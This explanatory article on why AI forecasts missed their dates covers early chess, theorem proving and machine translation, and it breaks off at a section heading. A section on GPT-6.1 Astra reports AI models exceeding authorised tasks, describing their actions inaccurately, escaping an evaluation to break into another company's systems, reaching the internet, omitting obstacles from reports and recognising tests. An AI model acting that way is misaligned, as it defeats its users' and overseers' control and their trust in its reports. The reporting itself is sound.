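# Unanticipated technical difficulties as a source of error in AI forecasts

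## What counts as an unanticipated technical difficulty

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have forecast their own progress since the 1950s, and many of the dates they predicted were too early. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be working on the hardest problems of science by 1978. Some forecasts fail because the money runs out or because nobody clearly defined success. Others fail even though the researchers had money and a clear goal, because of an unanticipated technical difficulty, which is a problem in the work that the forecaster did not account for.

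Muehlhauser (2016) traced these and many other early predictions to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project. He places the peak of the optimism between 1956 and 1973, and found that later writers exaggerate how optimistic the field was. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines of adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The short timelines in the famous predictions were a minority view by then, so looking only at famous failures makes the field's record seem worse than it was.

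### The forms of a forecast

The simplest forecast is a date, with or without a margin of error. In 1959 Good put a "really useful artificial brain" 20 years away, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means 13 to 30 years, or 1972 to 1989. A forecaster can instead give a probability that something happens by a date. In 1965 Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century. Probabilities are harder to mark right or wrong. Events given a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten, so a single miss shows little. Checking whether 60% was the right number takes a long run of resolved forecasts, which AI doesn't have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked,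 lists this lack among the field's main weaknesses.

A forecaster can also extend a trend, which requires a measure of progress. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare AI systems. If it has 200 programming problems and a system solves 80, the score is 40%. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so no benchmark can track progress indefinitely. Time horizon avoids that ceiling, at least in principle. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system that succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer one hour has a 50% time horizon of one hour. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known series of these measurements. If the horizon grows exponentially from one hour in January to two hours in July,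 its doubling time is six months.

Trend extrapolation means extending a measured past rate of change into the future. If the horizon is one hour today and doubles every six months, it will reach 128 hours, a little over three working weeks, after seven doublings, or three and a half years. This dated forecast is as definite as Simon's, and it is derived from two numbers. The calculation includes no obstacles. Its only assumption about the work is that whatever has kept the rate steady will continue to do so.

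### Four conditions

A missed forecast is a case of unanticipated technical difficulty when four things hold:

1. Someone made a forecast with a date, or with a rate from which a date follows.
2. The forecaster gave a reason to expect progress by then.
3. An obstacle in the work itself was missing from that reasoning.
4. The obstacle accounts for the delay: without it, the researchers would have met the date or come much closer to it.

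A case counts only if someone actually made the forecast, which rules out some of the best-known stories. In 1970 *Life* magazine printed a prediction by Marvin Minsky, another of the founders, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it. Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with the reporter, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Muehlhauser also lists plain errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", so the quotation is poor evidence of what anyone expected.

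When a forecast states its reasons, a later reader can look for the mistake in them. Good argued in 1962 that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby but only about a million of those years to develop the human form, so the hard part should be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, more money would buy a baby's intelligence, and slightly more would buy Newton's. A reader can ask which of these steps failed, but none of them yields the year 1978, which Good offered as a guess "for what it is worth". Simon's chess forecast drew on a broader idea, since many of the early researchers believed that a program that mastered the game would reveal the principles of all intelligent behaviour.

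Some forecasters had already allowed for technical difficulties. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project, said in 1977 that further progress needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and would take five to 500 years. His forecast allowed for almost any difficulty, but its range was too wide to be useful for planning.

Proving that the obstacle caused the delay is usually the hardest part, because it depends on what would have happened without the obstacle. The best evidence is that researchers had the means to continue, tried, and repeatedly failed in the same way. Danny Hillis remembered MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 as being in "explosive growth". When he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, the simple demonstrations had turned out to be only simple demonstrations, and their methods did not seem to work on larger problems. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that this pattern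 recurs throughout the field. Hillis's account describes an obstacle in the work well, but it is one man's memory and includes no dated forecast, so it does not by itself qualify as a case of unanticipated technical difficulty.

### Other causes of a missed date

Histories of AI offer lost funding more often than any other rival explanation for missed forecasts. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. A few years later the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities on the basis of a report by James Lighthill. A translation forecast due in the 1970s would have failed partly because few people were still working on translation. But before the US cuts, the committee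 had already found that the work had not succeeded. When a technical obstacle drives funders away, the obstacle explains the original miss, while the lost funding explains the further delay. Historians also disagree about whether AI as a whole was short of money. Nils Nilsson, himself an AI researcher, calls the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes" because government and industry kept funding AI for its promised applications.

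Slow adoption can make a forecast wrong even when the technology exists. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers in a large 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. If these dates are right, a forecast of full automation by 2060 would fail without any technical obstacle. Simon also distinguished capability from adoption in 1960. He thought machines would be technologically capable within twenty years of any work a person can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs in which they had a comparative advantage.

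When a forecasting question is vague, nobody can settle whether the forecast was right or wrong. In a 1957 talk, Simon promised machines with a range as wide as the human mind's "in a visible future", and computer-written music that critics would accept as having "considerable aesthetic value" within ten years. Only the music prediction has a definite deadline, and it doesn't specify which critics must agree or how much value is "considerable". Wording also affects the forecasts people give. According to Sarma and colleagues, different framings of the same definition shift survey estimates by ten to fifteen years.

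A forecasting question can be clear and still rely on a faulty measure. OpenAI found that some tests in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, rejected correct solutions, which can make scores level off while systems keep improving. Contamination, in which test questions leak into a system's training data, inflates scores and makes results on a later, cleaner test look like a setback. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate (systems score close to the maximum) within two years of release, and after that, flat scores show only that the test has become too easy.

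A company can also pause training on purpose. In September 2026 OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days later, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If a forecast was off by those 11 days, the forecaster misjudged the company's decisions but may have judged the research correctly.

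### A hard case: GPT-6.1 Astra

Another OpenAI decision from the same month is harder to classify. On 28 September, the company said it had shelved the release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately.

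October was a forecast only in a loose sense, since it was the company's own launch target and not a published prediction. There was a clearer reason to expect progress. OpenAI had described the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. The company had based a test on a July 2026 incident in which its agents (AI systems that act through software tools) escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The test gives a model a hard or impossible task and records whether it oversteps its limits. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Anyone extrapolating from only these two results would have expected the next model to behave at least as well.

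Measurements from outside the company pointed in the opposite direction. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, measured how often OpenAI's models carried out an unsanctioned attack through the software supply chain in simulated cyber tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, and 0% for the older GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the models may have recognised the simulation, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary use. Still, they make the reason for optimism look weaker than OpenAI's own figures did.

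OpenAI had only partly anticipated the obstacle. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. The trade-off here is clear enough, since GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop short when a task gets hard, but had become worse at keeping to its permissions. OpenAI almost certainly knew about that tension, but it seems not to have expected this version to come out worse than the last, because Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company still had to investigate what had caused the regression.

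The case therefore involves both a technical difficulty and a policy choice, and how much of each depends on how one reads the forecast. If the forecast was that OpenAI would have a model that finishes harder tasks by October, it was right, because the company had one in September. If the forecast was that the model would also keep to its permissions, it failed for a technical reason, because the engineers had not combined the two in time. The policy choice was to require both before release. A company with a lower bar could have released the same model on schedule. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* points out that the model that reached the internet was a different one, so the training pause does not explain the shelving.

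OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after it dropped GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The delay from the October target was between 17 and 47 days. It is less clear whether the engineers removed the obstacle. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. GPT-6.2 Astra performed much as GPT-6 Astra had on most alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model acts as its developers and users intend), but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the faults that had led OpenAI to drop GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good scores harder to trust, and thezvi argues that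 unchanged scores on ageing tests amount to a regression.

OpenAI may have dealt with the other fault by moving the balance back towards asking. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI warns developers that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. This fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The difficulty delayed OpenAI by a few weeks, and part of it seems to remain.

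### Stopped, slowed or bypassed

A delay of a few weeks is small, but obstacles differ enormously in how much they affect a forecast's date. In the earlier example, a time horizon of one hour doubles every six months and should reach 128 hours after three and a half years. Suppose researchers meet an obstacle at the end of the first year, when the horizon is four hours. If they can't overcome it, the horizon stays at four hours and never reaches 128 hours by that method.

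If the obstacle only slows progress, so that each doubling now takes a year, the five remaining doublings take five years and the total comes to six. A lasting change like this in a trend's rate is a trend break, as distinct from scatter around the trend. A break can be hard to see at first. Six months after this one, the horizon would be about 5.7 hours instead of the eight hours expected from the old trend, and an imprecise measurement can hide a gap of that size.

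Researchers may also get around the obstacle with another method. If finding it takes a year and progress then resumes at the old rate, they reach 128 hours after four and a half years. If the other method is available immediately, they lose no time. In that case, the forecaster's reasoning was incomplete but the forecast date was still correct, so under the fourth condition the obstacle doesn't count as an unanticipated technical difficulty.

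Those harmless obstacles make it harder to learn from past forecasts. An obstacle that delays the work produces a failed forecast that historians can find, while one that researchers quickly get around usually goes unrecorded. Even a long list of failures therefore cannot show what share of obstacles caused delays. A forecaster needs to know both that share and the length of the delays to judge how far such obstacles should lower confidence in an extended trend.

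## Exponential search: the obstacle in chess and theorem proving

Herbert Simon's chess forecast was one of four he made in a talk in November 1957, each with a ten-year deadline. Besides the chess champion and the well-received music, he expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs. The chess and mathematics forecasts ran into the same obstacle. A chess program has to choose among moves, replies and replies to those replies, and a theorem prover has to choose among steps of deduction. In both tasks the number of possibilities multiplies at every step, a growth that AI researchers call the combinatorial explosion.

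### The successes behind the forecasts

Simon had some evidence for his optimism. With Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, he had written the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs by trial and error, using heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide what to try next. Dreyfus (1965) reports in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* that in 1957 the program proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Chess programs had also begun to work. In 1956, a group at Los Alamos wrote one that beat a beginner on a reduced six-by-six board. A year later, the Bernstein program, running on an IBM 704 computer, played two "passable amateur games" on the full board. In checkers, Arthur Samuel's program eventually beat a former Connecticut champion.

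By 1958, experience with logic and chess had persuaded Newell, Shaw and Simon that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power they still needed. They had only a handful of programs to extrapolate from, and no measured rate of progress. Newell had been much more careful in 1955, when he surveyed the mechanisms a chess program might use and found them so complicated that it was "impossible to predict whether they will work".

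Papert (1968) reports in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a draft MIT memo, that Marvin Minsky proposed some simple rules for finding geometric proofs during a summer meeting in 1956. Before anyone had written a program, the researchers applied the rules by hand to the theorem that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The usual school proof draws an extra line down the middle of the triangle, but Minsky's rules led to a proof without one. It compares triangle ABC with its mirror image ACB. The two sides and the angle between them match, so angle B equals angle C. The proof was old (Dreyfus traces it to Pappus, around AD 300), but nobody at the meeting had expected it.

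Herbert Gelernter built these rules into a program, and by 1958 it was proving theorems with a skill that Papert thought some high-school students could envy. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that three years earlier most people had thought the geometry machine would not exist by then. He forecast that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in another three years, and said that "hardly an expert will contest the assertion". He took the sceptics' mistake about geometry as a reason to discount their doubts about number theory.

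### What followed

Gelernter's forecast for number theory had not come true by the end of 1963. Dreyfus called it the first forecast in the field with a deadline short enough for events to have discredited it completely. Gelernter's program could reject a proposed step in a geometry proof if a diagram showed the step to be false. Number theory has no such diagrams, so geometry may have been an unusually easy subject to start with.

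Chess programs did little better. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat the Newell, Shaw and Simon program in 35 moves. In 1963 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that their program, the Los Alamos one and the IBM one all played at about the same mediocre level. Their General Problem Solver, a more ambitious successor to the Logic Theorist, could solve puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. But in December 1962 Newell listed the basic problems of organising such programs and admitted that most of them were still at least partly unsolved.

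The logician Hao Wang later wrote a program that proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without heuristics, using a systematic procedure suited to this particular branch of logic. His result weakened the case that the Logic Theorist's methods were a first step toward general intelligence.

### How fast the possibilities multiply

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. The opponent has about 35 replies to each, so looking one move ahead for each side means considering 35 × 35, or 1,225, lines of play. Looking *n* half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one move by one player, means considering about 35ⁿ lines. For six half-moves, that is about 1.8 billion lines, which would take a computer 31 minutes at a million lines a second. Seven half-moves would take 18 hours, and eight would take 26 days.

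Faster hardware adds little search depth. A computer has to be 35 times as fast to look one half-move further. Making it ten times as fast adds log 10 / log 35, or about 0.65, of a half-move. A thousandfold gain in speed adds not quite two half-moves, and a millionfold gain not quite four.

Checkers is easier than chess because it has fewer legal moves per position, on average about seven against 30 by Papert's count. With seven moves per position, a search of 1.8 billion lines reaches about 11 half-moves ahead instead of six. Samuel could therefore get good checkers from a method that played chess poorly, and success in checkers was weak evidence of how soon programs would play chess well.

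The same arithmetic applies to proofs. If ten rules of deduction apply at each step, a five-step proof is one of 100,000 sequences, which a computer can search easily. A 20-step proof is one of 10²⁰, and searching them all at a million sequences a second would take about three million years. A program that finds short proofs quickly may therefore be far from able to find proofs four times as long.

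### What pruning changes

No serious chess program examines every line. The programmer can prune the search in two ways, one safe and the other risky.

The safe method is now known as alpha-beta pruning, and researchers worked out versions of it from the late 1950s onwards. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level. If it then finds that one reply to a second move wins its queen, it can drop that move without looking at the other 34 replies, because the opponent could always choose the reply that wins the queen. The program still chooses the same move as if it had examined everything. How much work it saves depends on how early it looks at the strongest replies. In the ideal case, for an even number n of half-moves, the number of final positions falls from 35ⁿ to about 2 × 35ⁿᐟ².

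| Half-moves ahead | Lines without pruning | Time at a million a second | Lines with ideal pruning | Time at a million a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds | 2,449 | 0.002 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes | 85,749 | 0.09 seconds |
| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days | 3 million | 3 seconds |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 87 years | 105 million | 1.8 minutes |
| 12 | 3.4 quintillion | 107,000 years | 3.7 billion | 61 minutes |

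Ideal pruning roughly doubles the distance a program can look ahead, but the work still grows exponentially. Each further half-move multiplies the work by about six instead of 35, so a computer ten times faster can look 1.3 half-moves further ahead.

The risky method is to discard moves that look bad before examining them. A program that keeps only seven plausible moves in each position has 117,649 lines to examine at six half-moves, but it will miss a brilliant queen sacrifice if its rules class sacrifices as implausible. Newell's first idea was to have the program occasionally consider such sacrifices at random. Dreyfus objected that it should consider them in the positions where they are relevant, and that nobody knew how to write rules to recognise those positions. He wrote that every heuristic then available either discarded some good moves or left the number of lines growing exponentially.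 A few years later, Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT used a workable compromise: it could examine all moves for the first few half-moves, to avoid simple traps, and search more selectively after that.

### A theory that came too late

Simon could do this arithmetic in 1957, but he had no way to know whether a cleverer method would make it irrelevant, as sometimes happens in mathematics. A theory that bears on that question was not published until 1971 and 1972.

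The theory of NP-completeness concerns problems whose solutions are easy to check. Given a timetable, for example, a computer can quickly confirm that no two classes share a room, even if finding the timetable was hard. Computer scientists call this family of problems NP. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP can be translated into a single problem, deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to "true" or "false" so that the whole formula is true. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems in scheduling, routing and similar fields are equally hard in this sense. Such problems are called NP-complete. If anyone finds a method for one of them whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's length, the same method will work for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists, but this remains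 unproven.

Cook's problem is very close to the Logic Theorist's task. In the simple logic of the program's 52 theorems, a formula is a theorem exactly when no choice of true or false for its variables makes its negation true. A fast general method for deciding which formulas are theorems would therefore settle a question that has been open since 1971. For the richer logic that mathematicians use in number theory, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide every case, but this does not rule out a program that finds many interesting proofs.

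The theory explains why researchers in several fields kept meeting the same difficulty, but it only partly explains chess. It describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, and a chessboard always has 64 squares. It also concerns the hardest cases and exact solutions, whereas a champion only has to play better than other people. So a forecaster who had known the theory in 1957 could not have derived a date from it, but would have had good reason to doubt that one more heuristic would be enough for chess and logic.

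### Lighthill's diagnosis and McCarthy's reply

James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, spent two months studying the field for Britain's Science Research Council. In his survey, which opens the 1973 *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, he identified one general cause of the field's disappointments, the "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion had rapidly cancelled out the benefits of faster computers. After 25 years, the best chess programs had reached the standard of an experienced English county club player, and masters beat them easily.

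Lighthill also noticed that the programs that did work were the ones people had given a great deal of knowledge about one narrow subject, such as a program that inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. In chess programs, that knowledge was in the formula for scoring positions, and the computer contributed mainly speed. He concluded that a general-purpose problem solver was as remote as ever.

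John McCarthy replied to Lighthill in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* (1974). He objected that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic, in the usual sense of the word, is a device for reducing it. Lighthill had used the word to mean stored human knowledge. McCarthy also thought that Lighthill had misjudged what mattered in chess. Experiments had shown that programs usually blundered because they had never examined the right line, and less often because they had scored a position wrongly.

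McCarthy did concede that some people had been briefly over-optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving. He also complained about researchers who invent a general scheme of intelligent behaviour, such as the General Problem Solver, and believe that any problem will fit into it. He said this belief had led to published predictions of what computers would achieve and by when. The predictions might have come true if the inventors had been right about their schemes.

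The two accounts are closer than their tone suggests. Lighthill's complaint was about the implications of the combinatorial explosion, which a researcher can know about for years and still underestimate. Simon certainly knew about it, but his reasoning left out the possibility that heuristics would fail to contain it. In that sense, the difficulty was unanticipated.

McCarthy bet £250 that chess programs would be better than experienced amateurs by 1978. He expected that master-level play would require programs to recognise general patterns in a position, not just search better. He lost the bet when the Scottish player David Levy beat that year's best program in a match.

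### Chess in 1997

In May 1997, almost thirty years after Simon's date had passed, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match.

Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second on specially designed chips, or about 36 billion in three minutes. At that rate it could have searched just under seven half-moves ahead without pruning, or about 13 with ideal alpha-beta pruning. In practice it searched about 12 half-moves ahead along every line it could not safely discard, and much further along a few forcing lines. The basic method would have been familiar to a programmer of the 1960s. Deep Blue differed from the programs of that time mostly in its hardware and in decades of refinement. Lighthill's point about human knowledge still partly held, because grandmasters helped IBM's engineers work out how to score positions.

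The arithmetic above helps explain the long wait. If computers double in speed every two years, they can search one half-move deeper about every ten years without pruning, and about every five with ideal pruning. Over thirty years they gain about six half-moves at best. Progress is slow and steady because hardware speed grows exponentially over time, but the computation needed also grows exponentially with search depth. The explosion therefore slowed computer chess without stopping it. Simon's theorem arrived at about the same time, on a generous reading of "important". In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to settle since the 1930s.

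The explosion may not account for the whole delay. Papert thought that the early chess programs had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of programming errors, and that all the experiments of the period had taken less effort than writing a new programming language. More people and more care might have produced a decent amateur program well before 1967, but they would hardly have produced a champion. Lighthill reports that by 1972 the big computer manufacturers had put considerable resources into chess for the publicity, yet the best programs still played only at club level.

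### Dreyfus against Papert

Eight years before Lighthill's report, Dreyfus described AI's history as a recurring pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". He found this pattern in game playing, problem solving and machine translation. He also discussed pattern recognition, but conceded that it had had no simple early successes, so it does not really fit the pattern.

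Dreyfus argued that a chess player first notices that a rook is undefended or that something interesting is happening on one side of the board, and only then counts out the possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a human player considers fewer than 100 positions before a move. According to Dreyfus, programs could only count, so they did well where counting was enough and failed where it was not. He doubted that such successes were steps towards the goal at all, and remarked that on the field's own definition of progress, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

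Papert's January 1968 memo is a furious reply to Dreyfus, but its main objections are serious. One is that Dreyfus never measured the stagnation he claimed. He did not say how he would assess progress or how much of it would refute him, and nearly all the programs he discussed came from an anthology of the field's earliest papers. A reader who looks only at first attempts will see early success and then nothing. Papert had a strong example in chess. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess", and while his next article was in press, Greenblatt's program beat Dreyfus himself. Dreyfus replied that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

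Papert was right about the measurement. But he supported his claim of steady progress with little more than his own assurance and a program's victory over one philosopher, and a single victory doesn't establish a rate of progress either. The most useful evidence was just becoming available. In 1967, Greenblatt's program entered ordinary tournaments and received a rating on the same scale as human players.

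Papert's second argument was that Dreyfus had mistaken maturity for stagnation. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, while their successors worked on metals or the mathematics of airflow, and many could not have built an aeroplane. In the same way, a researcher who studies one specific problem in chess is doing more advanced work than someone who writes another complete but feeble program. This is a fair description of how research develops, and it explains why an outsider can miss real progress. But it doesn't support Simon's forecast, which was about a finished program that would be champion. A field can mature as Papert describes and still reach a predicted goal thirty years late, and the emergence of many specific technical problems may even be a sign that it will.

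Papert's third objection was that the failure of one algorithm does not show that a problem is unsolvable. Dreyfus thought programs could play checkers well because they could calculate all possibilities up to twenty moves ahead, while chess was out of reach of such methods. Papert pointed out that even with only five moves per position, twenty half-moves produce more than 32 trillion sequences, about as many as there are microseconds in a year. Programs did not play checkers that way, and the two games differed only in degree. He complained that Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better.

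That was the right question, and for chess it was not answered until 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by searching through possible moves, without anything like a human player's ability to spot an undefended rook. Dreyfus seems to have been right about how people play but wrong to infer that a machine could not play as well by another method. McCarthy, who knew far more about programming, made much the same mistake about master-level chess.

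Dreyfus did much better than the optimists on timing, however. He noted in 1965 that their forecast had a computer becoming chess champion within two years and that nothing in sight was close, and he was right. Half a century later, Muehlhauser judged the 1965 paper's criticisms of the AI of its day largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He adds that Dreyfus often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when the context shows he meant one programmed with the methods of the time. On that reading, much of Papert's attack targets a stronger claim than Dreyfus needed. Even the weaker claim doesn't quite hold for chess, because Deep Blue largely used a method of the time on vastly faster hardware.

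### Who made the bold forecasts

Dreyfus reports that a Russian cyberneticist called Simon's ten-year estimate for chess conservative. But most early publications in AI contain no forecast of how quickly the field would advance, and Muehlhauser found that the bold forecasts came from a few prominent people. Of the 65 published forecasts of human-level AI in a collection he examined, only five were made before 1971 by the earliest AI scientists.

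Minsky disowned the best-known forecast, the "three to eight years" attributed to him in *Life* magazine. In an interview published in 1997, he called it "made up" and recalled sharing McCarthy's view that the wait could be anything from a few years to several centuries. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing that view before 1981, so he may have misremembered.

The forecasts Minsky published under his own name were bold, but they allowed much more than eight years. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. If so, the surviving forecasts overstate how confident the field was.

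## Unstated knowledge: the obstacle in translation, vision and expert systems

Chess programmers could calculate how fast the possible moves multiply, but researchers in translation, computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from a human expert) could not estimate their obstacle in advance because they did not know it existed. The obstacle was the large amount of knowledge that people use but cannot list, such as how big things are, what usually goes inside what, or how a cup looks from the side. A programmer who builds a skill by writing down what people know will leave out most of this knowledge, and will usually discover the gap only when the program fails.

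### The Georgetown demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which almost at once printed English translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, had organised the demonstration with IBM. The *Christian Science Monitor* quoted his forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" electronic translation might well be an accomplished fact in important fields of several languages.

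Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains that the program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings. The stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle" depending on its ending. The dictionary listed both translations, along with a code that made the program check the next item. If that was the ending *-a*, the program printed "angle", and if it was *-ya*, "coal". Other rules swapped two neighbouring words or left one out.

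Dostert thought this approach would scale up with relatively few additional rules. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) reported his estimate that scientific and technical literature might need as many as one hundred rules, and the *New York Herald Tribune* gave the same number for a vocabulary of 20,000 words. The dictionary would then be 80 times as large, with only about 17 times as many rules. That is plausible if the new sentences resemble the old ones.

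The team had chosen the sentences for the 1954 demonstration to suit the program's rules. None of the 60 or so sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. The program never chose between more than two translations of an item and never looked beyond the items next to it. It avoided the problem of verb endings by storing phrases such as "is determined" whole. Hutchins concludes that it could have handled more chemistry sentences only if they followed the same patterns. The 20 or so sentences on general topics, which impressed the journalists most, depended on dictionary entries written for the demonstration. In 1956 Georgetown received money for a full project, nominally from the National Science Foundation but in fact from the CIA. The new team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and abandoned it.

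A lack of effort does not explain the missed date. In his survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated that work on machine translation grew from the equivalent of about three full-time people and little more than $10,000 in 1952 to between 200 and 250 people and $3 million by 1958. Dostert can fairly claim that his group lost two years waiting for funds, but the translations had still not arrived by 1961, five years after the funding began in 1956.

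### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician, started working on machine translation at MIT in 1951 and was probably the first person to spend more than half his working time on it. He thought the early progress had misled people, because the many problems researchers had solved quickly were "just the simplest ones" and the few that remained were very hard.

Bar-Hillel illustrated this with a twenty-word Russian sentence in which several words have more than one possible English translation, allowing a few tens of thousands of English versions in all. Suppose a program settles all but four of the words, and each of those four still has three possible translations. That leaves 3⁴, or 81, versions. If there were 30,000 to begin with, the program has eliminated 99.7% of them and seems nearly finished. But Bar-Hillel assumed that only 12 or 13 words were ambiguous at the start,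 so about a third of those are still unsettled, and they are the hardest ones. He doubted that any existing method could get that far without damaging the translation. He compared this misjudgment of the remaining work to what other researchers had called the "80% fallacy", the belief that the last fifth of a job takes a fifth of the effort.

Translating some of the remaining words required information that no dictionary contained. Bar-Hillel argued this in an appendix to the survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), using a short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." John is very happy.

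In English, a pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Most languages have separate words for these, so a translator has to choose. Every reader chooses the playpen without hesitation, and Bar-Hillel's explanation was that readers know the relative sizes of the objects. They know that a writing pen is about as thick as a finger, that a toy box is big enough to hold toys, that a playpen is big enough to hold a child, and that a thing cannot be inside something smaller than itself. They also have to assume that the circumstances are ordinary, because in a fairy tale a box might be inside a fountain pen. None of this is in the story, and few readers notice that they have used it.

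Researchers usually hoped that a program could work out an ambiguous word's meaning from the words around it. Warren Weaver, whose memorandum had started much of the research, suggested in 1949 that a program would only need to look at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they use what they already know. He gave two sentences to show why neighbouring words are not enough. The pen is for writing in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it is an enclosure in "The inkstand was in the pen". Both sentences contain the same words, so a program that associates "inkstand" with writing will get the second one wrong.

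Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why they shouldn't give the machine this knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and that even this would not be enough, because what people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when needed rather than storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances. He concluded that no "existing or imaginable program" could settle the meaning of "pen" in the story.

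Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and thought they might be rare in some scientific texts. But if they occurred at all, a human editor would have to check the output. He therefore recommended that people and machines share the work, an arrangement he thought could soon be commercially useful.

In 1966, the US government's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported on whether machine translation could produce useful text without human translation or editing. In a text from the committee's work, Pierce (1965) cited the Georgetown project as proof that nobody had met that standard, even after eight years of work. Hutchins objects that ALPAC compared the project's later output, which needed heavy editing, with the 1954 sentences, which needed none because the team had picked them. The objection is fair, but it doesn't weaken the finding,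 since the later output did need editing. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, and that for a long time researchers preferred not to mention their interest in the subject.

According to Prószéky's *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*, researchers had also tried adding knowledge about word forms, grammar and meaning before the money ran out, but this did not bring the expected improvements.

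### The summer vision project

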